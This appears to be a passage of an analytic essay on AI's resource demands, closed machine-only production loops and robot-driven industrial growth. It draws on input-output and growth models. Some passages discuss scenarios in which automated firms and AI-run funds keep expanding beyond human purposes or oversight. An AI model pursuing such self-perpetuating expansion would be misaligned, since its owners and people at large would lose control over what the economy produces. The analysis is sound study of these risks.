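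AI demand is displacing consumer demand more directly in memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips close to the processor to move data quickly. Micron, one of the three largest makers, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. A factory that switches 30 of every 100 silicon wafers to high-bandwidth memory therefore makes 30 fewer wafers of memory for phones and laptops, and the new memory holds only about as much data as 10 of those wafers would have. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could better supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

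Makers of phones and games consoles must then pay more for memory, fit less of it or raise their prices. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. AI is not the only cause, because memory prices have risen and fallen in cycles for decades and manufacturers cut production after a glut in 2023. Estimating AI's share would require something like the PJM monitor's method, which here would mean recalculating the price without AI orders. In an ordinary cycle, new factories would eventually bring consumer prices back down.

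### Who uses the computing

Higher bills and scarce memory show competition for resources, but a new hospital or a popular phone can also create such competition. Applying the test of derived demand requires following the computing to its final user, and the records for this are poor. The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often or how intensively people use AI.

Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion went to research and development, mostly experiments rather than the final training of released models, and about $2 billion to running models for users. The split has probably changed since, as AI companies now have far more customers. The experiments still serve people if people use the resulting products.

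Simple questions from people account for very little of the electricity data centres use. The IEA estimates that if every conventional web search became a short AI text query, those queries would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' consumption. Generating video, working through long chains of reasoning and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text query. Data centres also do much work that involves no AI, such as streaming films and storing company records.

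Alphabet's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. That is about 4,000 words a day for every person on Earth, so people are clearly not reading most of it. Much of it is probably documents fed into the models, computer code and intermediate reasoning.

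Text that nobody reads can still serve a person. Someone who asks an agent to compare fifty insurance policies may read only one paragraph at the end, but the agent does all of the work for that person. The number of tokens passed between machines therefore doesn't measure how much demand serves machines rather than people.

Nobody can currently measure the share of computing that serves other AI systems and never reaches a person. A cloud provider's records show which account pays, but not whether a person is waiting for the answer. If an agent buys a service from a second agent, which then buys computing from a third company, no single firm has records of the whole chain. Even with full records from every company, training runs could not be classified, because the same model may help a doctor one day and an automated trading program the next.

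### AI in the design and running of data centres

AI systems already do some of the work of designing and running data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes one such system. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. DeepMind reported average savings of around 30% on cooling energy. Operators set the limits and could take back control at any time.

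Job scheduling, which assigns computing tasks to servers, offers a smaller percentage gain across far more equipment. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves programs, had found a better scheduling rule. By the company's own figures, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it was short enough for engineers to read and check before putting it into service. The company also reported that AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip, a change that had to pass the normal verification.

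Chip layout is more contentious. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human engineers. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method and found that human experts and an older optimisation technique often did better. Google's researchers objected that the test had skipped a training stage essential to the method. Google has used the system's layouts in its own AI chips, but how much the system improves on good conventional software is still disputed.

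Grid operators use AI to monitor transformers and other equipment for signs of failure, and to carry more power over existing lines. The IEA considers these uses important, but the energy companies it surveyed said a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to wider use. Engineers still approve new equipment and are accountable for blackouts, so the grid is slower to automate than a data centre with a single owner.

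In each of these cases, people chose the goal, and the measured gains were lower costs. Cheaper cooling and computing also encourage companies to build more, so AI that makes data centres more efficient may still increase their total electricity use.

### An investment boom or an early machine economy

The simplest explanation for the build-out is that customers want more computing than companies can supply. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Ynet. Amazon's cloud business brought in $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. These revenues equal about half of the four largest firms' capital spending in the quarter, although they also have to cover running costs, and the new equipment will last for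 several years. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also describes strong demand for AI alongside enormous spending.

Human owners still react to that spending. The four firms lost almost $900 billion of market value after they published these results. The IEA expects the pace of construction to depend on investors' confidence, because the firms can no longer pay for it all themselves.

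The first argument that an early machine economy exists is that little of the firms' money now goes back to people. In the first nine months of 2026, the four firms invested $496.7 billion, almost exactly the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares, a common way to return money to shareholders, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. AI agents are also becoming a larger source of demand for computing, and AI research uses a share of that computing that outsiders can't see.

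Railway and telephone companies also reinvested heavily for long periods, and they were building to serve people. Today's shareholders have accepted lower payouts because they expect larger ones later, and human boards make the decisions. The available evidence better fits an ordinary investment boom, possibly one that will end in losses. It doesn't rule out a gradual shift towards building for machines, since investment would be rising for now in either case.

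If sales to people, and to firms that ultimately serve people, stopped growing for two or three years, investors in an ordinary boom would withdraw and construction would fall sharply. In a machine economy, construction would continue because AI systems were buying enough from one another to pay for it. A government might also keep building for military reasons, so continued construction would indicate a machine economy only if there were evidence that AI systems were funding it. Regulators could start collecting that evidence before any slowdown by requiring cloud companies to report how much computing they sell to agents whose own customers are also agents.

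## Could production run without people?

AI systems could keep an economy going by trading with one another only if they could also do the work behind that trade. At present, people make the chips, repair the power lines and own the companies. A closed production loop is a set of industries that supply all of one another's inputs and need no human workers or customers. Whether such a loop could exist depends partly on engineering and partly on what owners do with their profits.

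### From a battery company to a closed loop

The blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) how a company that makes batteries for electric cars might gradually lose its connection with people. At first, everyone has a human reason to take part. The inventor believes in technology, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

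Each step could raise profits, but only the last one removes the final consumer. If this happened everywhere, it would create what Alexander calls an ascended economy. Andrew Critch later described a similar idea as a production web. Such an economy would open mines, lay railways and show all the usual signs of growth.

The essay's smallest loop has two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 30 tonnes before it wears out, 10 tonnes of steel become one robot, then 30 tonnes of steel, then three robots. If the robot wore out after mining enough ore for only eight tonnes, both companies would shrink with every round, no matter how much they traded.

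Alexander doubts that anyone would set up a production loop with no human customers. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other customers, and later companies supplied the earlier ones. A loop without people would meet no existing demand, so nobody would have a reason to finance it, and it could form only by accident. His example of an accident is a book about fly genetics whose price two sellers' pricing programs pushed above $20 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other stayed just below the first, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The example shows that automated rules can combine into a pattern nobody chose, but nobody bought the book at that price and the programs never produced anything, and sustaining a steel industry would be much harder.

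A loop could also form without an accident, as with the solar farms whose owner eventually leaves an agent to keep reinvesting. Alexander considers another gradual route, in which a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any consumer, and each layer serves the next slightly imperfectly. If each layer lost 2% of the purpose passed to it, about 13% of the original would remain after a hundred layers. But a supplier that makes the wrong thing usually loses its customer, so errors probably don't accumulate this steadily.

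He also expects people to remain the ultimate shareholders, because somebody had to invest in the first company. A philanthropist might endow an automated charity for mathematical research, but a charity with 0.1% of all wealth would have only about 0.1% of the influence over what the economy produced. This is reassuring only if the charity's share stays small. If it reinvested everything and grew by 10% a year while everyone else's wealth grew by 5%, it would own as much as everyone else combined after about 150 years.

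Alexander does not predict an ascended economy. He thinks an AI far more capable than people would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### The "who buys?" objection

L Rudolf L's short story "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023) takes its title from a phrase by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and depicts such an economy after the people have gone. Two explorers orbit a future Earth that has no lights and sends no radio signals. Factories cover the land, and convoys of driverless vehicles cross at junctions without stopping. Inside one building, the explorers' rover finds an assembly line making purple plush toys. Vehicles carry clothes between warehouses until the clothes are recycled, and new cars are recycled without ever being driven by anyone.

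One reader asked who would buy what the automated firms produced, since companies need customers to make a profit and AI systems have no use for consumer goods such as plush toys. The author replied that automated firms can be one another's customers. A chip maker needs electricity and a power company needs chips, so each can pay the other. The author agreed that the exact scenario was unlikely but considered this general kind of failure plausible. It would require AI systems that could run an economy but were not wildly superhuman, with no single system in control.

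The reply works better for the story's mines and power plants than for its toys. Making toys uses up cloth and electricity, but toys are not an input to anything, so they don't help the loop continue. If toys took 10% of everything the loop produced, a rival loop that made no toys would grow about 11% more each period and be over eight times as large after 20 periods. Toy production could continue only if someone or something kept paying for it, perhaps because a firm's proxy objective was the number of toys delivered and nobody changed it. Hairdressing and other services for people would stop.

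In *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek rejects as a fallacy the idea that people are necessary to provide demand, and describes a working economy in which machines produce solely for machines. His *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) lists among its main contributions a demonstration that such an economy is feasible. At the opposite extreme of his model, machines receive only what they need to keep operating, while people receive their own earnings and all the rent from scarce resources. He interprets this as an economy in which people own everything, including the machines.

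Graeme, a commenter on Alexander's essay, made a better version of the objection by arguing that even if AI made nearly everyone economically obsolete, a few million very rich people would still own the AI systems and would presumably want things. Companies can sell to each other, but their human owners could still take the profits and spend them on yachts. The "who buys?" objection is therefore wrong about what is physically possible, but it raises a serious question about why owners would let machines consume everything.

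### Production as a table of inputs

An input-output table lists how much each industry needs of the other industries' products. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and governments still publish them. The tables show household purchases separately, as part of final demand. An economist can set household purchases to zero and still calculate whether the industries produce enough to replace what they use up.

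The mathematician John von Neumann published a growth model in 1937 that works in a similar way. Industries in his model make goods out of one another's goods. Workers' food and other necessities count as a cost of production, like fuel for an engine. Von Neumann assumed that the supply of labour could grow without limit as long as workers received these necessities, and that everything left over went back into production. The model economy grows steadily even though nobody in it buys anything for pleasure.

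A simple example has two industries, one making machines and the other producing energy. Each uses up all its inputs within one period.

| To make one unit of | Machines used | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The loop starts with 100 machines and 618 units of energy. During the first period, it uses 71 machines and 472 units of energy to make 236 new machines. It uses the other 29 machines and 146 units to produce 1,459 units of energy. This uses up the original stock, but the loop now has about 2.36 times as much of both machines and energy and can repeat the process on a larger scale.

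The rate of growth comes from a number that mathematicians call the largest eigenvalue of the table. For this table, the eigenvalues λ are the solutions of

(0.3 − λ)(0.1 − λ) − 0.02 × 2 = 0,

and the larger solution is about 0.424. In words, when the two industries are in the right proportions, replacing what a period's production used up takes 42.4% of its output. The other 57.6% is surplus. If all the output goes back into production, the next period's output is 1 ÷ 0.424, or about 2.36, times as large. If the largest eigenvalue were above 1, the industries would use up more than they made, and the loop would shrink to nothing even if it reinvested everything.

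Human workers can be added to the same table. If each machine took an hour of work to make, and supporting a worker for that hour took 0.05 machines and 0.5 units of energy, making a machine would in effect use 0.35 machines and 2.5 units of energy. The largest eigenvalue would rise to about 0.481, and the loop would grow 2.08-fold per period instead of 2.36-fold. In purely arithmetical terms, replacing a worker with a robot that takes fewer resources to maintain has the same effect as finding a more efficient engine.

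The example assumes unlimited ore and land, and a period could last a month or a decade, so the growth factor doesn't measure how fast a real economy would grow. Von Neumann's assumption that all the surplus goes back into production matters even more, because it means his model shows that an economy without final consumers can grow, but not that its owners would choose to run it that way.

### One task that only people can do

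Von Neumann assumes an unlimited supply of workers, which hides a constraint that appears when the number of people is fixed. In the machine-and-energy example, one in five new machines might have a fault that takes a person five hours to repair, an average of one hour per machine made. People can supply 1,000 hours of repair work per period.

| Period | Machines made with no human task | Machines made with human repairs |
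|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 236 |
| 2 | 557 | 557 |
| 3 | 1,316 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,106 | 1,000 |

The repairs make no difference for the first two periods. From the third period on, machine production stays at 1,000, even though the loop has enough machines and energy to make many more. Further growth depends on how fast people can add repair hours or shorten each repair.

A small human task can therefore set a firm limit on the number of machines, and only eliminating the task removes that limit. Shrinking the task delays the limit briefly. Halving the repair time raises the limit to 2,000 machines, which the loop would reach less than one period later. Cutting the repair time by 99% raises it to 100,000, which delays the limit by a little over five periods.

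The repairers would be in a strong bargaining position, because each extra hour they worked would make it possible to build another machine from materials that would otherwise sit idle. *The Economics of Transformative AI* gives a similar account of industrial history, in which labour became the bottleneck once people could keep adding machines and factories, and its scarcity raised wages. Living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. If AI and robots could replace both mental and physical work, labour would be reproducible too, and it would lose the scarcity that made it valuable.

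### What would have to be automated

To run a full production loop without people, machines would have to extract and refine materials, generate power, make parts and chips, build and install equipment, transport everything and maintain all of it. AI systems would also have to handle purchasing, accounting and planning. Many of these activities are already highly automated in normal operation, but people still step in when something breaks or changes.

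Some industries need few people for daily operations but still depend on them for maintenance. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, and its staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Mechanics still service the vehicles on site. Refineries and smelters run for long periods with small crews, then bring in many contractors for major overhauls. Solar farms need almost nobody to operate them, but people install the panels and replace failed electrical equipment.

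Even FANUC's robot-building factories depend on parts from many suppliers, and making some of those parts still involves manual work, such as cleaning castings and assembling wiring.

Chip fabrication still depends on people, although few work on the production floor of a modern plant, where overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines. Specialist engineers install and service the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, and each contains around 100,000 parts. A production system that ran without people would have to make these machines, their mirrors and lasers, and the very pure chemicals used in the plant, as well as the chips.

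Weight is a poor measure of how close a production loop is to closure. If a loop made 99% of its equipment by weight and imported only its chips, a fixed outside supply of chips would still limit its growth, just as human repair hours do in the example. Engineers who work on self-copying machines sometimes call parts that the machines cannot make for themselves "vitamins".

Maintenance is difficult to automate because repairs involve unfamiliar faults, corroded bolts and equipment partly blocked by other machinery, while production lines repeat the same motions. The two steps furthest from automation are probably maintenance and the manufacture of chip-making equipment, although no survey covers every industry in enough detail to rank the steps reliably.

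A loop might not have to do things the way people do. In the example, the owners could scrap every faulty machine instead of paying someone to repair it, but they would then have to make 1.25 machines for each one that worked. This raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.5, so the loop doubles each period instead of growing 2.36-fold, but human working hours no longer limit it. Engineers could also design a loop around older, simpler chips, which would be easier to make but would run AI systems more slowly. Closure might therefore come sooner through wasteful methods than through robots that can repair anything, though it would rarely make sense to scrap a power station because of one faulty valve.

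Office work needs no robots, but AI agents are still too unreliable to do all of it unsupervised. The law can also require human involvement, as in Britain, where every company must have at least one human director. Such a rule would formally keep a person in the company, but a director who approved every recommendation from an AI system would have little effect on what the company produced.

### Automation that starves itself of investment

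Some economists expect automation to run out of money before it could form a closed loop. Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs developed this argument in "Robots Are Us", using a model in which software competes with the people who write it. Kotlikoff explains the argument in plain language in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*

People in the model live for two periods. They work and save when young, then spend everything when old and leave nothing to their children. Young people either write code or provide services, which Kotlikoff represents with priests. Companies make goods using code and physical capital, such as buildings and equipment. All new capital comes from what the young save from their wages.

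A technical advance then makes code last longer. If companies need 100 units of code and none survives from one generation to the next, each generation of programmers must write all 100. If 70% survives, each generation needs to write only 30 once the stock of old code has built up. Programmers therefore compete with code that earlier generations wrote.

Income first rises and then falls. Better code makes programmers more valuable, so their wages go up. Some priests become programmers, which reduces competition among the remaining priests and raises their wages too. Young people save more, and the additional capital increases output further. But as code accumulates, companies need fewer programmers. Wages and savings fall, followed by investment. Output can end up permanently lower than before the code improved. Programmers who earned far more than other workers during the boom can later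 earn far less.

The same mechanism is easier to calculate in a simpler model from three of the same economists. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, divide capital into robots, which produce goods without workers, and machines that people operate. Investors choose whichever earns more. When robots become more productive, investors put less money into machines for workers, so each worker produces less and earns a lower wage. If robots and people make identical goods, the wage is

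w = (1 − ε)(ε/Θ)^(ε/(1 − ε)),

where Θ is the output from one unit of robots and ε is the share of income that goes to machines in production with workers. This version sets the number of workers and their general productivity to 1. If ε is one-third, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of robot productivity, so doubling Θ lowers wages by about 29%.

The following figures come from applying these equations to an economy where young people save 30% of their wages. Robot productivity doubles from 2 to 4, and total output before the doubling is set at 100.

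| | Before | First generation after | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 62.5 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Income from capital | 37.5 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Total output | 100.0 | 119.2 | 97.2 |

Output jumps at first because the economy still has the capital people saved when wages were higher. The retirees who own that capital receive most of the gain. Workers then earn less and save less, so the next generation has 29% less capital. Output settles almost 3% below its original level, even though each robot produces twice as much.

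Sachs and colleagues raise robot productivity from 1.25 to 2 in the first of their own simulations and find a similar temporary boom, but every later generation is worse off than it would have been without the improvement. Adding a tax of about 70% on income from capital, with the revenue paid to young workers, keeps young people's total income and savings at their previous level, so every generation benefits from the better robots.

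Their second simulation improves robots every five periods and includes goods and services that only people can provide. The first two improvements eventually make people worse off, and the third leads to repeated booms and slumps. After the fourth, the economy grows indefinitely. Robots have become so productive that the prices of human services rise sharply, which increases wages, savings and investment. With the spending and saving rates from the first simulation, this growth requires capital to return about 7.6 times the original investment over a generation, or roughly 7% a year if a generation lasts 30 years.

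People's services don't limit robot production in this simulation, unlike repairs in the machine-and-energy example, because making robots doesn't require those services. A fixed supply of human massages, for example, can become expensive without slowing robot factories. But if only people can repair the robots, the supply of repairers limits the whole economy.

The starvation result depends heavily on who saves. Kling, in *Four Forces Watch*, was highly sceptical of "Robots Are Us" because it used separate generations of this kind. Many other growth models treat a family as if it lived forever. In those models, parents share the gains from automation with their descendants, mostly through inheritance, so investment can continue after wages fall. Kotlikoff replies that there is little evidence of such widespread generosity in advanced Western economies, where older generations leave large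 public debts and environmental damage to younger ones. But he says very wealthy people might own more than they could spend and leave the rest to their children. If a few people own most AI systems, that exception could cover much of the economy's capital.

### Who has to reinvest

In the simpler robot model, full automation would end production within a generation or so. Without workers there would be no wages, and without wages nobody would save to replace capital as it wore out. Von Neumann's model instead assumes that everything beyond the cost of production is reinvested. The collapse in the first model and the self-sustaining production in the second therefore cannot both describe the same machines under the same owners.

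In the machine-and-energy example, the loop grows only if its owners reinvest more than 42.4% of output. If they reinvest half and consume the rest, it grows by 18% per period. If they reinvest 40%, it shrinks by almost 6%. The retired owners in "Robots Are Us" reinvest nothing, so production there depends on new savings from workers.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes another way the economy could collapse: the owners want too little. Machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts, but the owners are satisfied with a total of 200 and have nobody to sell the rest to. Most of the machines sit idle, and there is no reason to build more. Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford have made similar arguments about automation leaving producers without customers. Kotlikoff's owners consume everything they have, while the owners in this example stop consuming almost at once.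 Either behaviour would prevent a closed loop from growing, but reinvesting the surplus would avoid both outcomes.

Several kinds of owner can keep reinvesting for longer than a human lifetime. Families pass on businesses, universities maintain endowments, and governments own industries. An AI-managed fund could do the same without needing retirement income. Companies also finance much of their investment from profits, as the largest technology companies do with their data centres. The generational models leave out this source of money.

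An economy could contain both kinds of owner. Suppose 95% of capital belonged to people whose holdings shrank by a fifth each period, and the other 5% belonged to a fund that reinvested everything in a loop that grew 2.36-fold each period. After three periods, the fund would have more capital than everyone else combined. Factories that sold to people could decline for lack of customers and investment while the loop expanded. For this to happen, the fund's machines would already have to be able to supply all their own inputs. Until they could, the fund would have to buy chips, repairs or other inputs from companies that employed people, and the decline of those companies would slow its growth.

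## How fast robot-built industry could grow

How fast a closed production loop grew would depend on how long its mines, factories and robots took to build copies of themselves. An industrial explosion is growth in physical production that accelerates once robots and automated factories can build more robots and factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides it into three stages, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then run autonomous robot factories, and finally manufacture with very small machines.

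Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid growth in robot-built industry to follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. Building a robot also takes longer than copying a program. One reader replied that firms might deploy general-purpose robots before the intelligence explosion, much as Tesla has already sold many cars that need only software to drive themselves.

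### Human workers under AI direction

AI systems could plan and supervise physical work before robots were good enough to do it, so people would do that work at first. An AI system might watch a new electrician through a headset camera and point out the right cable, or notice that a bricklayer will run out of mortar before lunch.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, and the summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years. They estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones, and AI direction could bring most people close to the best. Better-run firms would add to the gain, and office workers replaced by AI could take manual jobs, which might double the manual workforce. If each worker produced three times as much and there were twice as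 many workers, output would rise sixfold, and better management would have to raise it by another two-thirds to reach tenfold.

A reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because many office workers might prefer to live on benefits. David Manheim objected that the estimate assumes a normal distribution of productivity and may miss workers who produce many times the average. Benjamin Todd answered that studies usually find a normal distribution, except in some elite office jobs.

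Materials seem a more serious problem than either. A bricklayer who works three times as fast needs three times as many bricks, and the brickworks need more fuel. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models a rapid build-out in which robots are also available, but electricity generation still takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Tenfold output within a few years therefore looks too high, unless production uses far less energy.

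### Autonomous robot factories

Human workers can only become so efficient, and further growth would require robots to replace them. The production loop as a whole would copy itself, so no single robot would have to. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the return on investing in robots and concludes that doubling times of months are possible if factory construction doesn't hold production back.

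A doubling time follows from how much a factory produces, how much a copy of it costs and how long its parts last. Suppose a complex of mines, factories and robots costs $1 billion to copy and produces $1 billion of equipment a year, after paying for the materials and energy it uses. Its parts last ten years on average, so replacing worn-out parts takes about $100 million a year. The other $900 million goes into new capacity. With continuous compounding,

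doubling time = 0.693 ÷ (output ÷ cost of copying − 1 ÷ lifetime) = 0.693 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.77 years,

or about nine months. The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| As above | 9 months |
| Each copy takes six months to start working | 13 months |
| Parts last two years instead of ten | 17 months |
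| Copying the complex costs $2 billion | 21 months |

If parts lasted only one year, replacing them would take the whole output and the complex would never grow.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the same kind of calculation for a whole economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He took US government input-output tables for 398 sectors, added the equipment each sector needs and the rate at which it wears out, and assumed that robots and computers replace all workers. He calculated von Neumann's growth rate, assuming all output is reinvested. The table below shows his results for plants that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance.

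| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to start working | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Results for other rich countries are similar. If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, doubling times would range from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data Binder distrusts.

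In an economy growing at this pace, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so Binder infers in his later article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his earlier figures, a tenfold cost increase reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen.

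The tables record what a steel mill uses, but not whether robots could run it. Binder accepts this. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026) commented that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculation mostly addresses the claim that growth this fast is physically impossible even with full automation.

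### Acceleration and very small machines

With fixed technology, the time it takes for the number of robots to double would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shorten because manufacturers usually reduce costs as they produce more. If robots took half as much effort to make, their number would grow twice as fast. Across the economy, production has had to double about three times to halve costs. Hardware industries have needed one to two and a half doublings, and some chemical and energy industries have needed ten. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots would need between one and five.

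Growth theory offers another reason to expect acceleration. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that doubling the number of workers and machines also doubles the resources for research, and because everyone can use a new idea at once, output more than doubles.

Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. After just over five years there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes about six and a half weeks.

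Davidson and Hadshar think nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures, could eventually make growth even faster. Small objects have more surface for their weight, so they can take in materials faster, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains as examples because the tiny machines would need fairly complex behaviour to build everything else in a modern economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds floating duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium with a reported doubling time of less than ten minutes.

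One reader questioned treating these biological copying times as a limit on machines, since evolution may not have found the fastest design. The comparison could also overstate how fast machines can copy themselves. A fruit fly grows on sugar that plants have already made, so it is not a closed production loop, and it doesn't have to make parts such as motors. Duckweed comes closer because it lives on light and dissolved nutrients. But Binder points out in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that even the fastest algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. These organisms show that very fast copying is possible, but not that anything copying that fast could also build a power station.

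Robots might also run out of room on Earth first. In the example above, reaching a doubling time of about three days would take 21 doublings, which would multiply the original number of robots by two million. Starting from five million, roughly the number of industrial robots now in use, that would be over a thousand robots for every person on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that robots could reach such a limit before the technology became this fast.

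### Ores and energy

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that scarce resources would stop an industrial explosion, because people have historically got around shortages by using less, substituting other materials and improving mining. A reader replied that for most of human history, the food the land could produce limited the population. Both are right about different periods, but the period in which people overcame shortages is short.

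Binder's metal-by-metal estimates mostly support Davidson and Hadshar. Iron is abundant. Copper is harder to supply because the average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% now. Doubling the economy would raise the equipment needed to mine a tonne of copper by about 40%, and growing it tenfold would more than triple the equipment needed. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, with thicker but lighter cables. Mining is also only about 1% of output, so even large increases in mining costs would have little effect on total costs.

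Oil is a tighter constraint. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and Binder calculates that the rest could not support an economy five times the current size with today's methods. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would greatly harm the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, would lower his estimate of the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

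Making solar panels also takes energy. Today's panels need about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that solar-powered factories could not double faster than that. Another replied that this limit applies only to current panels. Panels designed to last one year instead of 25 need much less material, and Binder calculated that a system using them, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he included the factories and the delays in building them, the shortest doubling time was about 16 days. This is a limit set by energy alone, and the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at commercial scale.

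Shortages could slow growth well before geological limits do. Another reader predicted that energy and raw material prices would rise sharply once robot factories needed them. Binder also expects prices of physical goods to rise early on, as investors outbid one another for machinery and construction workers. In his model, this delays the build-out by a few years, until the new mines and power plants are running.

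### Chips, permits and experiments

Chip plants may be harder to multiply than mines. A commenter on a version of Binder's analysis titled *AI Industrial Takeoff* suspected that production of advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by expanding more. The commenter answered that this depends on whether extra money can speed up such a complex industry, and that the shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling. In the fourth part of his series, Binder conceded that chips, robots and vehicles could plausibly constrain growth more than energy does. For now, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory supports the commenter's view.

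The number of chips needed is very uncertain. Binder assumes that a million billion operations a second can match a human brain. On that assumption, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building, replaces over a hundred workers. The plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, a server would replace about 1.3 workers. With labor at $30 an hour and 2,000 hours a year per worker, the server would take more than five years to pay for itself.

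Construction also takes time. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that equivalent projects outside China take two years or more. Binder finds that even if materials went into buildings an average of two years before the buildings came into use, the economy would double in about 17 months.

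Permits can have a stronger effect, because they can limit the number of sites as well as delay them. If a region with 100 factories approves ten new ones a year, it needs ten years to double, however quickly the factories could copy themselves. Binder responds that developers would move to places with fewer rules, and that some country would always accept them. This is plausible for a factory, but less so for a copper deposit or a chip industry that depends on one Dutch supplier.

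Binder's calculation leaves out slow experiments because it assumes no new research once automation is complete. Davidson and Hadshar can't leave them out, because the acceleration they describe depends on robots becoming easier to make. Engineers can run a gearbox hot and fast to imitate years of wear, but corrosion and the ageing of seals are harder to speed up. Fast growth makes these durability tests more important. If the number of robots doubles every six and a half weeks, more than 99% of them are less than a year old, so a fault that appears after a year could already be built into nearly all of them. If the number doubled every 20 years, only about 3% would be less than a year old, plus replacements for worn-out machines.

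### Tasks that resist automation

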